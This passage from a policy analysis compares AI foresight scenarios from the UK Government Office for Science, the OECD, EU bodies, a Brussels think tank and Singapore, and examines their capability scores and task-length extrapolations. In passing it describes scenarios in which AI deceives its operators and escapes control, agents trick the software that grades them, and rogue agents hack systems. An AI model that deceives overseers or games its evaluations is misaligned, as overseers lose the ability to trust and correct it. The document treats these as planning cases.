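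High adoption also requires investment in computing power to accelerate worldwide, training to keep getting more efficient, and AI to become much cheaper than an employee for the same job. Organisations have to change how they work, Britain has to keep its access to foreign models, and neither regulation nor a public backlash can hold adoption back. The office calls this combination highly uncertain. High adoption is even more demanding in "Transformation Economy", where AI can replace most remote workers only from 2029, leaving employers two years at most to reorganise and dismiss people on that scale.

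### What changed from the first set

The sixth uncertainty, labour displacement, is new. In 2023 the office treated jobs as part of the level of use, but it has since separated the two in response to reviewers' comments. The new score helps distinguish scenarios with similarly high adoption. "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy" score 4 and 5 on adoption but 2 and 4 on displacement, so a junior accountant would have better job prospects in "Augmented Growth". The office also renamed "safety" as "security" and moved constraints on development, such as shortages of data, from the access axis to the capability axis.

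Annex C pairs each new scenario with its closest predecessor. "Slow Burn" replaces "AI Disappoints" because the office now thinks AI is unlikely to have conclusively disappointed by 2030, when companies could still find new uses for existing systems. "Open Frontier" replaces the AI "Wild West" and includes more of the benefits of open models. Its capability score drops from 3 to 1, but its AI is more capable than before because the scale has moved up. On the old scale, a score of 1 went to "AI Disappoints", in which AI still struggled with multi-step tasks. The top of the scale has moved from "Initial AGI" to systems that outperform experts at nearly everything. The office now advises policymakers not to fixate on AGI, which has no agreed definition and isn't necessary for AI to transform society.

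GO-Science explains only some of the changes in Annex C. It says "Transformation Economy" scores 5 for adoption, when its predecessor, "AI Disrupts the Workforce", scored 3, because many firms have to use AI before it can displace many workers. It does not mention that the capability score fell from 4 to 3 and the safety score from 5 to 4.

The office also scores distribution in "Slow Burn" inconsistently, with a 3 in the narrative and an increase from 1 to 2 in Annex C. The 3 better fits the story, in which open-weight models have narrowed the gap and competition has made AI widely affordable. The mismatch doesn't affect the plot, but a department that enters the scores in a spreadsheet should take them from the narratives.

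The biggest change is in the choice of scenarios. The first set had two about advanced AI that might escape control, "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge" and "Unpredictable Advanced AI". The office merged them into "Take-Off" because they overlapped. This made room for "Augmented Growth", which the office added to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities. It had deliberately left out a scenario of this kind in 2023.

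"Augmented Growth" does not fit the policy-off rule well. In this scenario, allies including the European Union and the Five Eyes nations have agreed safety standards for the most capable systems. Britain is one of the Five Eyes, so its government must have negotiated and signed them. Officials testing a proposal for British diplomacy on AI standards would find that the scenario assumes it has already succeeded.

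The office's instructions for backcasting, which means working backwards from a desired future, let officials combine desired outcomes from several scenarios. *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026), a Global Government Forum news article for public servants, described the method more narrowly, as choosing a desirable scenario and working backwards from it. Combining outcomes seems wiser than treating the one favourable scenario as the goal, because even in that scenario many employees cannot work when the software fails and some countries may be secretly breaking the safety rules.

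### Limits and gaps

The Government Office for Science lists several limitations of the scenarios. None of the six axes directly covers social effects such as loneliness, inequality or job quality, though the narratives touch on some of them. Shortages of computing power, energy and data could hold back AI in more futures than the scenarios suggest. Public trust could be one of the most important influences on adoption, especially if distrust led the government to intervene. The policy-off rule excludes such intervention, so officials cannot use the scenarios to explore its effects.

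No 2026 scenario combines very capable AI with low adoption, although the office accepts that the two could coexist. The first set included one that did, "Unpredictable Advanced AI", which scored 5 for capability and 2 for use. Only two of the 2026 scenarios show highly capable AI in ordinary working life, with capability at 3 or above, adoption at 4 or above and no security failure. In both, AI does not outperform experts in all areas.

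AI that outperforms experts at virtually everything appears only in "Take-Off", which has the worst possible security score. Officials therefore can't use the five scenarios to test a policy against such AI when it stays under human control. The office has reasons for pairing the two. It argues in its evidence annex that safety measures tend to lag behind capability, that no known method reliably makes AI systems follow their operators' intentions, and that investment in capability may be more than 100 times investment in research on this problem. With only five scenarios, it makes sense to use one for the most dangerous combination.

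But in the same annex the office acknowledges that existing safety methods may prove adequate, or that AI systems may absorb human values from their training data. Its 2023 scenarios also included something close to the missing case. "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge" scored 5 for capability and 4 for safety, with serious doubts about whether that safety would last. According to Annex C, the office lowered the safety score to 1 to reflect the scenario's main themes and incorporate those of "Unpredictable Advanced AI". It did not argue that advanced, well-controlled AI had become implausible.

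The gap limits what officials can learn. Suppose the health service considers letting the most advanced AI choose cancer treatments. In "Take-Off" the plan looks reckless, because the system deceives the people who run it. Health officials can't learn from that result what to do if the AI is trustworthy and better than any oncologist. Doctors might then have to justify overruling it, the health service might depend on one American supplier, and patients might die because of each year of delay. "Take-Off" leaves out that possibility, so caution seems to have few drawbacks, as it did throughout the 2023 set.

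The office comes closest to this case in its outlook to 2040 for "Transformation Economy", where it warns in one sentence that people will probably lose influence as they delegate more decisions to AI, even if the systems remain secure. It does not say who would still hold power or how a government might respond.

Departments can fill the gap themselves. Trajectory 3 in Annex A contains no hidden goals or sabotage. The office encourages officials to use the trajectories separately and write their own narratives, as the health department has done with three of the scenarios. A department could combine Trajectory 3 with the description of a security score of 5, in which AI systems act as intended and people can understand their reasoning. It would then have to work out who owns the systems, how many people still have jobs and whether Britain can afford access.

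## How does the OECD put numbers on its AI scenarios?

The OECD scenarios by Hobbs and colleagues deal only with AI capability, which the British scenarios present on its own only in an annex. Their paper, which the Strategic Foresight Unit drafted and the OECD published in February 2026, describes AI in mid-2030 in four scenarios: Progress Stalls, Progress Slows, Progress Continues and Progress Accelerates. Each scenario includes scores from 1 to 5 that compare AI with people on nine abilities. Each also includes a list of task lengths that extends METR's time horizons, the length of task that AI completes half the time, to 2030.

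The team reviewed the research and interviewed nine specialists, mostly in computer science and robotics. It refined the scenarios after feedback from an OECD expert group. Delegations from nine countries, including Britain, India and Brazil, also contributed. The result is a working paper, not an official OECD position.

Hobbs and colleagues list government policy among the possible causes of all four OECD scenarios, so the scenarios do not follow the British policy-off rule. Progress might stall because governments restrict AI, for example, or because researchers run out of ideas. An education ministry can use Progress Stalls to ask which skills pupils would need in that world, but not to find out what difference a new AI law would make.

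### Nine abilities, five levels

The scores use the OECD's AI Capability Indicators, a scale still in its trial version. According to the OECD, a network of AI researchers, psychologists and other experts developed it over five years, and 32 of them wrote the technical report behind it. The OECD says that level 1 covers things AI mastered long ago and that at level 5 AI can replicate every aspect of the human ability. The levels describe what a system does accurately and consistently, so occasional successes don't count.

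| Ability | Late 2024 | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
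| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Metacognition means monitoring one's own reasoning, including knowing what one does not know. Physical manipulation means handling objects, such as picking up an egg without breaking it. Robotic intelligence is much broader and includes acting independently in a natural setting, dealing with people and taking ethics into account. A home-care robot would need it to decide what to do when a patient refuses to be washed.

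A single score can hide large gaps. The leading systems could search huge amounts of information but learned almost nothing from everyday use, and the experts gave them a single 3 for knowledge, learning and memory. The levels are also ranks, so the step from 2 to 3 may not be as large as the step from 4 to 5, and the average of a column would mean very little.

The starting scores describe AI in late 2024, but Hobbs and colleagues date the changes "from 2025". During 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad and at the world finals of a university programming contest. In the Progress Stalls scenario, AI stops improving soon after 2025 but still has its late-2024 scores in 2030. Either the gains of 2025 were too small to raise any ability by a full level, or the scores in that scenario were about a year out of date.

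The team calls its scores for 2030 hypothetical and uses them to convey roughly how capable AI would be. It does not calculate them with a formula. The OECD (2026) has also matched the scale's nine indicators to occupations to measure how exposed different jobs are to AI.

### Four speeds of progress

In the Progress Stalls scenario, the best AI of 2030 is much like the best AI of 2025. It answers knowledge questions well but makes up some of the answers, and it needs people to supply context and check its work. Companies keep finding new uses for it. Hobbs and colleagues compare this future to the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots, because drag increases rapidly near the speed of sound.

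In the Progress Slows scenario, AI becomes a useful assistant. It can do well-defined computer tasks that would take a person hours or days, such as comparing suppliers and placing an order. It is still poor at learning new skills after release, and robots mostly stay in controlled places such as warehouses and laboratories. The historical parallel is antibiotics. Researchers discovered many between the 1940s and the 1960s, then fewer once they had found the easy ones.

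In Progress Continues, AI can do many professional tasks that take a person about a month, as in the middle British trajectory, but only if the work is entirely digital. People set the goal and the limits. The system learns on the job to some extent, by keeping records and being retrained regularly. The team modelled this scenario on Moore's law, the doubling of chips' computing power roughly every two years over five decades.

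In the Progress Accelerates scenario, AI matches or surpasses people at most or all cognitive tasks. It pursues broad goals, revises them when circumstances change and learns continuously. Robots do complex work in many industries, though most are still worse than people at jobs they weren't specifically built for. The scenario's parallel is DNA sequencing, whose cost efficiency improved faster than exponentially between 2000 and 2020 as new methods replaced old ones.

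These comparisons make the four paths easy to remember but are not evidence for any of them. The team picked each technology because its history fit one of the paths, and nothing about aircraft or microchips shows which technology AI will resemble.

### The arguments for and against

Much of the disagreement is about whether AI's gains in mathematics and coding will spread to other work. Hobbs and colleagues report that gains from reinforcement learning, which relies on answers that software can check, appear to spread less well than gains from the older method of training ever larger models to predict text. The Progress Continues scenario becomes more plausible if the newer gains do spread. Otherwise, AI could get much better at proofs and still handle a planning dispute badly.

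The case for a stall rests partly on GPT-4.5, which OpenAI marketed as its largest model. OpenAI charged $150 for a million tokens (word fragments) of its output, 15 times the price for GPT-4o, yet users who compared answers did not prefer it to an updated GPT-4o. Users did not prefer GPT-5 either, although it scored 99.6% on questions from a high-school mathematics competition and GPT-4o scored 42%. Some of the experts suggested that most users never ask questions hard enough for them to notice the difference, and others have pointed to GPT-5's cooler tone. The ratings are therefore poor evidence that capability had stopped rising.

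A complete stall also requires researchers to run out of useful ideas. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months. Hobbs and colleagues think some further innovations are likely by 2030, so Progress Stalls is the hardest of the four scenarios to defend on their own evidence.

The OECD cites cost in support of its Progress Slows scenario. Each generation of OpenAI's GPT models has used about 100 times as much computing power as the one before, and investors may not keep paying for such increases. But in late 2025 investors showed little sign of stopping. Analysts expected the five highest-spending American companies to invest a total of $736 billion over 2025 and 2026.

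Progress Continues requires these inputs to keep growing. The team cites estimates that developers could train a model in 2030 with 10,000 times the computing power used for GPT-4. The training run might need about 6 gigawatts of electricity, when all US data centres were using about 20. That seems feasible if developers spread the work over several sites. But more computing power may not be enough if AI still can't learn from experience or notice that it has gone off track.

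The Progress Accelerates scenario depends mostly on how much AI speeds up the work of AI developers, and trials have produced conflicting results. In experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, programmers with AI assistants completed tasks 26% faster. In a different trial, experienced developers working in their area of expertise were about 20% slower with AI, although they believed it had made them faster. Even a large gain in coding speed might not speed up AI research much if researchers had to wait for computing time to run their experiments.

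The experts mostly expected something between Progress Slows and Progress Continues. But they had little confidence in their predictions, and all of them thought a wide range of outcomes was plausible.

### When abilities improve at different rates

The four main scenarios assume that the nine abilities keep improving at roughly their current rates relative to each other. Hobbs and colleagues relax this assumption in eight variants, two for each scenario.

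"Forgetful AI" is a version of Progress Continues in which developers fail to solve the problem of memory. The rating for knowledge, learning and memory stays at level 3 instead of reaching level 4. Social interaction and problem solving are also rated a level lower, because both depend on remembering what happened before. Such a system could audit a charity's accounts in an afternoon but would make a poor social worker, because it would struggle to build an understanding of a family over months of visits.

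In "Digital-Only AI", another version of Progress Continues, AI falls short in the physical world. Vision scores 3 and the two robotic abilities stay at 2, while all other scores match the main scenario. A labour ministry would learn different things from the variants, since Digital-Only AI threatens bookkeepers far more than plumbers, whereas Forgetful AI leaves opportunities for people who are valued for knowing a client or workplace well.

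The scale does not go high enough for "Superintelligence", a version of the Progress Accelerates scenario. The OECD scores seven abilities at ">5" and the two robotic ones at 5. A ministry can tell from these scores that AI has passed human level, but not whether it is slightly better than a good civil servant or beyond anything people can follow.

### From 137 minutes to 24 days

The task lengths come from an annex in which Hobbs and colleagues extrapolate trends in seven kinds of task. They had the best data for software engineering. The best software horizon at the time was 137 minutes, and the team assumed that it had been doubling every seven months. If that continues, the horizon after *t* months is

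137 × 2^(*t*/7) minutes

and five full years of doubling give

137 × 2^(60/7) ≈ 52,000 minutes ≈ 870 hours

| Scenario | Assumption | Published length in mid-2030 | Length in hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | Plateau at twice the starting value | 4 hours | About 4.6 |
| Progress Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days | 48 to 72 |
| Progress Continues | A doubling every seven months | 24 days | About 585 |
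| Progress Accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | More than 1 month | More than 730 |

The 24 days for Progress Continues match eight doublings, which give 585 hours, only if a day is counted as 24 hours. Eight doublings take 56 months, about the time from October 2025, when the team's evidence ends, to mid-2030. The team does not give a starting date, so this is a reconstruction. A full 60 months would have given 870 hours. The team stopped extrapolating at one month, which it set at 43,830 minutes, or about 730 hours, so Progress Continues would also have been listed as "more than 1 month", and the published software figures would no longer have distinguished it from Progress Accelerates.

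Counting in 24-hour days makes the tasks sound shorter than they are. METR times people while they work, and 585 hours is more than 14 weeks at 40 hours a week. A minister who reads "24 days" will probably imagine about five weeks of work. In the narrative, the same systems do tasks of roughly a month with high reliability. That better fits a stricter measure, the length of task a system can complete 80% of the time. For GPT-5 that was 26 minutes on software tasks, and five years of doubling would turn it into about 165 hours, or one month of full-time work.

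In Progress Slows, the doublings take 7, 9.1, 11.8, 15.4 and 20 months. The horizon reaches 37 hours after the fourth doubling, at 43 months, and 73 hours after the fifth, at 63 months. Mid-2030 falls between these two points, which agrees with the published figure of two days.

The formula for Progress Accelerates soon stops making sense. The doublings take 7, 6.3, 5.7 months and so on, and however many there are, together they never take more than

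7 / 0.1 = 70 months

The horizon would therefore become infinite during 2031. No one can test an AI system on a task that would take a person centuries, which is one reason to stop at a month, as the team did.

Hobbs and colleagues call the 10% "relatively arbitrary" and give dates for other rates. Progress Accelerates would arrive in 2027 if each doubling came 30% faster than the last, in 2034 at 3%, and in 2037 with no acceleration. Arrival in 2037 implies about 20 doublings, which would make the horizon roughly a million times longer than in 2025. The scenario's "more than 1 month" is therefore a very low minimum, since steady doubling would pass one month around 2030.

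The text of the same annex lists GPT-5's horizon as 217 minutes, but the table lists 137. METR's estimate is about 2 hours 17 minutes, which is 137 minutes, so someone probably read "2:17" as 217. The team evidently used 137 in its calculations, because the figure for Progress Stalls is four hours, and doubling 217 minutes would give more than seven. Using 217 instead would have moved the dates in Progress Continues forward by less than five months.

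The choice of doubling time matters far more. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the team's source for data on other kinds of task, also reported that software horizons had been doubling about every four months since 2024. If the pace of 2024 and early 2025 continued, AI would reach the one-month limit in about 33 months, sooner than the roughly 41 months in the OECD's acceleration scenario, Progress Accelerates. The meaning of "progress continues" therefore depends on whether a planner extends the trend since 2019 or since 2024.

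The estimates for other kinds of task are shakier:

| Kind of task | Starting horizon | Doubling time | Progress Continues, mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhD-level science questions | 741 minutes | 2.5 months | 1 month |
| Computer use | 1.8 minutes | 4 months | More than 1 month |
| Web navigation | 2.5 minutes | 5 months | 14 days |
| Driving without intervention | 93 minutes | 20 months | 1 day |

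Some of these results do not follow from the published inputs. At one doubling every five months, web navigation would reach about seven days in five years, half the published figure. The team may have started from an older test result or rounded the doubling time. For science questions, the team published "more than 1 month" in Progress Slows but only "1 month" in Progress Continues, even though AI improves faster in that scenario.

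METR had warned that the result for any single benchmark was noisy. Many of the tests had no timings of real people, so METR estimated how long the tasks would take. On the science questions, the best models did almost as well on long questions as on short ones, so METR could not measure their horizon reliably. The 741-minute figure should therefore carry little weight. Hobbs and colleagues treated the extrapolations as one input among many and relied more on the research literature and the interviews.

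### Into the International AI Safety Report

The scenarios reached a wider audience when Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) included all four in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment that governments requested at the 2023 AI Safety Summit. The OECD describes its paper as a contribution to that assessment. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including the OECD, nominated experts to advise on the report.

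Bengio and colleagues kept the narratives, the causes and the historical parallels. They left out the eight variants and most of the numbers, including the indicator scores and the extrapolated task lengths. They also compared the AI to useful assistants in Progress Slows, expert collaborators in Progress Continues and human-level remote workers in Progress Accelerates.

This shorter version can confuse a careful reader, who could easily conclude that current trends fall short of the Progress Continues scenario. Bengio and colleagues write that, at the current rate of improvement, AI will complete software tasks that take several days by 2030, but a few pages later, in Progress Continues, it completes tasks that take a month. Part of the difference is that the estimate of several days requires success 80% of the time.

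The OECD also included numerical forecasts in the same chapter as its scenarios. In a pilot study, forecasters who specialise in AI gave a median probability of 20% that AI would make six years of progress in two over the next few years. Skilled general forecasters gave 8%. Both figures suggest that forecasters took a sharp acceleration seriously but did not expect it. Neither is a probability for the Progress Accelerates scenario, which requires AI to reach human level across cognitive work.

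The safety report does not independently confirm the OECD's range. Seven of the nine specialists whom Hobbs and colleagues interviewed also had roles in the safety report, Yoshua Bengio as its chair and the others as senior advisers. Members of the report's writing team had also contributed to the OECD paper.

At least one government has repeated the range. The web page *International AI safety report 2026*, from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, summarises the report's possibilities for AI up to 2030, starting with a slowdown or plateau. A website summary is much weaker evidence of influence than a reference to the OECD paper in a decision on, say, school curricula or energy supply. It is unclear whether any government has cited the paper in such a decision.

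## What have European Union foresight services said about AI capabilities?

The foresight services of the European Union (EU) have written a good deal about how AI might affect Europe but much less about how capable it might become. Their main reports of 2024 and 2025 describe trends, add a few remarks about when human-level AI might arrive, and set out choices for politicians. The closest European counterpart to the British and OECD scenarios comes from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank outside the EU institutions.

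### Who does foresight in the EU

The Joint Research Centre (JRC) is the science service of the European Commission, which proposes EU laws. The JRC supplies evidence to policymakers, but its publications do not necessarily reflect the Commission's position, according to a notice at the front of its *Generative AI Outlook Report* (2025). The Commission publishes the Strategic Foresight Report under its own name and sends it to the European Parliament and to the Council, where national governments meet. It published one every year from 2020 to 2023 and the next in September 2025. In the *2025 Strategic Foresight Report* (2025), the Commission wrote that it embeds foresight in its policymaking, planning and preparedness.

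The European Parliament has a research service that writes for its members, and it takes part in the European Strategy and Policy Analysis System (ESPAS), an informal network of nine EU institutions and bodies. ESPAS publishes a report on global trends before each political cycle for incoming leaders to use. The fourth report, *Global Trends to 2040* (Noonan, Drozd and colleagues, 2024), came out on 15 April 2024 and covers ten topics from geopolitics to health. The Parliament's Members' Research Service (2024) presented it as a way to build awareness of a changing context, not to predict events. The report is separate from the similarly titled American *Global Trends 2040*.

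ESPAS reports are not binding, so they affect decisions only if leaders or their staff choose to use them. Stephen Quest, who chaired the network, said it had a "nudge" effect that encouraged the institutions to build up their own foresight teams. He also acknowledged that elected politicians tend not to look beyond their own mandate. The *Strategic Foresight Report 2025* from the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an advisory body of employers, trade unions and civic groups, called for a permanent mechanism to feed into the Commission's foresight work.

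### What the reports assume about AI

ESPAS returned to AI in November 2025 with the paper *Artificial intelligence, quantum and cybersecurity by 2040*, which officials from the Commission, the Parliament and the Court of Auditors helped to prepare.

| Report | Method | Looks ahead to | Assumption about capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noonan and colleagues, April 2024 | Published sources, discussions across EU institutions, horizon scanning | 2040 | Generative AI could be a "peer" to people towards 2040 |
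| European Commission, September 2025 | Recent strategies, a public call for evidence, consultations | 2040 | No level and no date |
| ESPAS, November 2025 | Literature, a workshop, expert interviews, questions to AI models | 2040, though many projections cover only the next couple of years | Human-level AI in two to three years, or in a decade or more |

None of the three describes alternative levels of AI capability. EU institutions publish many studies, so a less prominent one may do so.

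Noonan and colleagues thought generative AI could be the biggest disruptor since the EU was founded, because of its potential effects on skills, the economy and the welfare state. They devoted half a sentence to generative AI as a possible "peer in human collaboration", and did not describe what such a peer could do, or what would follow if it arrived in 2030 or not at all. Planners therefore can't tell from this which AI capabilities to prepare for.

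In the November 2025 paper, ESPAS defined AGI as AI that can perform any complex intellectual task a human can, including learning independently and applying its knowledge in new contexts. It said AGI could develop into superintelligence, but that this was not inevitable and depended on the key players' choices. It reported that some experts expected AGI within two to three years and others in a decade or later. For the shorter estimate, it cited an article by Vladimír Šucha, whom it had also consulted.

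The gap between those two dates affects almost everything else in the paper. If AGI arrives in 2028, a pupil who starts secondary school in 2025 will still be there. If it arrives after 2035, that pupil will have been working for years. ESPAS reported the disagreement in one sentence and gave a single set of recommendations, whereas scenario writers would describe both futures and test their advice in each. For example, ESPAS advised the EU not to give up on general-purpose AI and suggested that Europe might catch up with smaller models trained on limited, high-quality data. That could work well if large models stop improving, but badly if progress keeps depending on computing power.

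ESPAS did give a range for the economic effects, though one end of it looks wrong. At the high end, it cited an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that generative AI could add 5.4% to 7% of global GDP each year. Against this it set a "more moderate" estimate, that AI would add 1% to 1.8% to annual growth in the US for ten years. Growth of that kind would compound:

1.01^10 ≈ 1.10 and 1.018^10 ≈ 1.20

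The American economy would be 10% to 20% larger after a decade, which is more than McKinsey's figure for the world. The moderate estimate is probably for the whole decade, not each year.

In its 2025 foresight report, the Commission called for "urgent reflection on various scenarios, including the extremes", but did not include any. Citing an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, it described AI as a force multiplier that gives people abilities once reserved for governments or experts, including the means to make advanced bioweapons. It mentioned superintelligence once, in a list of controversial technologies that also included deep-sea exploration and dimming the sun to cool the planet. The Commission called the report transitional and promised that the series would explore alternative scenarios from 2026, when its theme would be the future of the EU in a changing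 world rather than AI.

According to *GenAI*, the launch announcement by Güell Paule (2025), the JRC's outlook was its first on generative AI. The JRC counted activities such as research, patents and business operations. The European Commission's *How is generative AI impacting our economy, society and policy?* reports that, by this count, the EU had 7% of the world's generative AI activity, the US 12% and China 60%. These shares are a poor guide to who has the most capable AI. ESPAS reported that in 2025 the US held 85% of the world's commercially available AI computing capacity, which is one of the main inputs to frontier AI.

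In June 2026 the JRC published a study of how civil servants use generative AI for tasks such as drafting emails and summarising reports, according to Knowledge4Policy's *GenAI in EU public administrations* (2026). The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, asked working groups about threats in 2030, and they agreed that AI and quantum computing could create weaknesses for attackers to exploit.

### The think tank's scenarios

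The Centre for Future Generations published five scenarios, *Advanced AI: Possible Futures*, in July 2025. In a joint paper with the Centre, RAND (2025) gave 2030 to 2040, or potentially earlier, as the plausible window for AGI.

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* arranges its scenarios along two axes, the pace of progress and the concentration of control. At the fast end of the first axis, AI automates AI research and capability grows rapidly towards fully autonomous, general-purpose agents. At the gradual end, progress levels off and developers turn to narrower systems. On the second axis, control lies either with a single dominant actor or with several competitors. The axes only partly explain the set of scenarios, because they would give four and the Centre wrote five, each with two endings.

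The fuller method was morphological analysis, which the British government had used in 2023. The Centre for Future Generations started from what it described as 25 parameters, though it lists only 22, and kept nine. Two of the nine describe capability directly:

- **Economically useful agents:** AI can reliably plan and carry out well-defined tasks of more than five steps that are common in low-paid to average-paid jobs.
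- **Automated AI research:** AI agents can make the whole process of AI research and development at least three times faster.

The other seven cover safety, one company's or country's lead over others, open-weight models, US-China rivalry, and an international agreement. The Centre left out job losses because it considered them largely a result of how autonomous AI becomes. By contrast, the British government made labour displacement a separate axis in 2026.

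Each parameter has two values, yes or no. This makes the capability assumptions easier to check than if they were scored out of 5, but it hides differences of degree. AI that made research 2.9 times faster would count as a "no", the same as AI that made no difference.

Nine such parameters give 2⁹ = 512 combinations. GO-Science never published the pairings it ruled out in 2023, but the Centre explained four of its exclusions:

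- Without automated research, the US and China would not start an AI arms race.
- Without automated research, it matters much less whether developers can make AI share their goals, so the Centre did not treat the two answers as separate futures.
- No developer can be a year ahead of all its rivals while the US is less than a year ahead of China, unless an international agreement coordinates development.
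- Powerful open-weight models always come with large-scale misuse.

The first two rules leave five of every eight combinations, the third leaves seven of every eight, and the fourth leaves three of every four:

512 × 5/8 × 7/8 × 3/4 = 210

The team used its own judgement and feedback from outside experts to sort what remained into about ten types of future. As in Britain, the choice of scenarios therefore depended far more on the judgement of the people involved than on the arithmetic. The fourth rule also reflects a choice about emphasis, since the Centre accepted that open models might not lead to large-scale misuse but thought the harmful cases more useful to policymakers.

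In the "Plateau" scenario, AI companies run out of good data, and adding computing power brings smaller and smaller gains. AI agents learn to trick the software that grades them instead of mastering their tasks. American investment stalls, and Europe uses open models to catch up. In 2027 the leading company bets on one last enormous training run. In the first ending, the run brings only modest gains, AI shares collapse, and by 2029 AI is a cheap and familiar tool. In the second, despite the scenario's name, the run produces a breakthrough. A rival then releases a comparable open-weight model, and a research collective breaks that model's safeguards. Hackers use uncensored versions to overwhelm small firms and town halls, until the EU turns ENISA into a police force with emergency powers.

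In "Big AI", agents transform whole sectors but still need human oversight. Leadership depends on computing power, a few companies take over the market, and Europe stalls because of internal divisions. In one ending, tireless digital workers drive growth at the expense of human labour. In the other, a handful of firms control AI so completely that even governments cannot challenge them.

The full set of scenarios ranges from a new AI winter, in which funding and interest collapse, to an intelligence explosion. The Centre also prioritised a scenario in which AI automates AI research, the US leads China only narrowly and no treaty restrains either country.

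Officials can use these scenarios to test policies, a task the EU's own reports leave to them. The Commission could, for example, test its plan for AI gigafactories, which are very large computing centres for training and running AI. In "Big AI", the plan addresses Europe's main weakness, though it may be too small. In "Plateau", training ever larger models is a poor investment, but demand for running existing models keeps growing, so the centres could still pay for themselves if their designers had planned for that use. ESPAS's suggestion to concentrate on smaller models does well in "Plateau" and badly in "Big AI".

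### Traces in EU decisions

The Centre's work shows up most clearly in other foresight work. ESPAS cited the five scenarios in its November 2025 paper and repeated one of their main conclusions almost word for word, that those who control the supply chain (model developers, chip suppliers and data centre owners) could concentrate power on an unprecedented scale. It did not reproduce the scenarios themselves. The Commission cited a different paper by the Centre, on AI and jobs, in its 2025 foresight report. These citations show that officials read the think tank's work, but not that it influenced any decisions.

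The dates suggest that foresight had little influence on the EU's largest decisions about AI. The EU adopted the AI Act, its main law on the technology, on 13 June 2024, only two months after the ESPAS trends report came out. It published an action plan for AI in April 2025, five months before the Commission's foresight report. In that report, the Commission praised the gigafactories and a code of practice for general-purpose AI as promising examples. These policies already existed, so the praise is not evidence that foresight produced them. Earlier foresight work may have played a part, but it is unclear whether officials used any of it in the impact assessments for AI laws, in the 2026 amendment to the AI Act or in deciding how much computing power to fund.

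EU foresight staff have stress-tested a technology strategy, though it covered quantum technology rather than AI. The Commission published its quantum strategy in July 2025. That November, the Parliament's research service turned the strategy's five main objectives into statements about 2040 and asked policy experts how each would fare in four general scenarios from the JRC. The resulting paper, *Future-proofing the Quantum Europe Strategy for 2040*, offers policymakers options for strengthening the strategy. Because the Commission had already adopted the strategy, the exercise could influence only revisions and implementation. A similar exercise for AI would need scenarios that differ in how capable AI becomes, because a plan that suits today's chatbots may fail if AI can do most office work.

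By late 2026, the European Commission was treating autonomous AI as a present danger. Its *Commission work programme 2027*, published on 4 November 2026, listed "rogue artificial intelligence agents autonomously hacking other systems" among recent shocks, alongside Russian attacks and extreme drought. A year earlier, ESPAS had named criminals and foreign states as the attackers in AI-powered cyberattacks, and had linked the loss of human control to AI that surpasses the brightest people.

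## How does Singapore's foresight centre treat AI?

The Centre for Strategic Futures (CSF), Singapore's foresight centre, is part of the Prime Minister's Office, so its staff work much closer to the people who set national priorities than their EU counterparts do. It has published material on AI since at least 2016, mostly about how AI might affect jobs, trust and a small country's access to foreign technology. Unlike Britain and the OECD, it does not seem to have published scenarios with different levels of AI capability.

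### From the defence ministry to the Prime Minister's Office

After the defence ministry experimented with Shell's method in the late 1980s, the government set up a Scenario Planning Office in 1995 to write scenarios for all ministries. In 2003 it renamed this the Strategic Policy Office. The new name reflected closer links between foresight and strategy, according to the Centre for Strategic Futures' *Who We Are* page. The centre's *Foresight 2019* (2019) adds that the office now also had to translate scenarios into strategy.

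The government created CSF inside that office in 2009 with a freer brief to look for blind spots, do open-ended research and try new methods. On 1 July 2015, CSF moved into the new Strategy Group in the Prime Minister's Office, which handles planning and coordination across government.

The move brought foresight and planning together, and one director, Charlene Han, heads both the Futures and Strategic Planning teams. The planners coordinate the choice of national priorities and align the ministries' work with them. If the Futures team concluded that AI might soon replace junior accountants, its director could raise this when the ministries next set priorities, without first persuading another office. But the Centre for Strategic Futures does not explain how a scenario enters the planning system, so having a shared director shows only that foresight staff have good access.

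Several ministries and agencies also have foresight teams of their own, and some of the most detailed public work on AI comes from them.

### The toolkit

CSF groups the tools of its "Scenario Planning Plus" kit by six purposes:

| Purpose | Example of a tool | What the tool does |
|---|---|---|
| Defining focus | Cynefin framework | Sorts problems by how well anyone can know cause and effect |
| Environmental scanning | Emerging issues analysis | Gathers new issues from leading thinkers in many fields |
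| Sense-making | Driving forces analysis | Ranks the forces behind change by their likely effect |
| Developing possible futures | Scenario planning | Tells stories of plausible futures to challenge assumptions |
| Designing strategies | War-gaming | Plays out strategies and conflicts in a fictional setting |
| Monitoring | Early warning systems | Tracks signs that a threat is getting closer |

The first row matters for AI because different questions about AI need different treatment. How much electricity a new data centre will use is a "complicated" problem in the Cynefin framework, since an engineer can work it out. Whether law firms will still hire graduates once AI drafts their contracts is "complex", because firms, universities and students will react to one another. The framework's advice for complex problems is to run small experiments that can fail safely.

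In early 2026 the Centre for Strategic Futures (CSF) published *Thinking About Tomorrow*, a handbook for officials. One of its tools is the 2×2 matrix, which combines two driving forces to produce four scenarios. As a hypothetical example, Singapore's tax authority might want AI to answer taxpayers' letters until 2035.

1. **Name the decision.** The authority can rent AI from an American company, run open-weight models on its own servers, or pay for both.
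2. **Scan for weak signals.** These are early, ambiguous signs of change, such as a cloud company that starts to ask where its customers' governments stand on export controls. The team groups related signals into driving forces.
3. **Choose two forces.** The team picks how much AI can do alone and whether foreign suppliers will keep serving Singapore.
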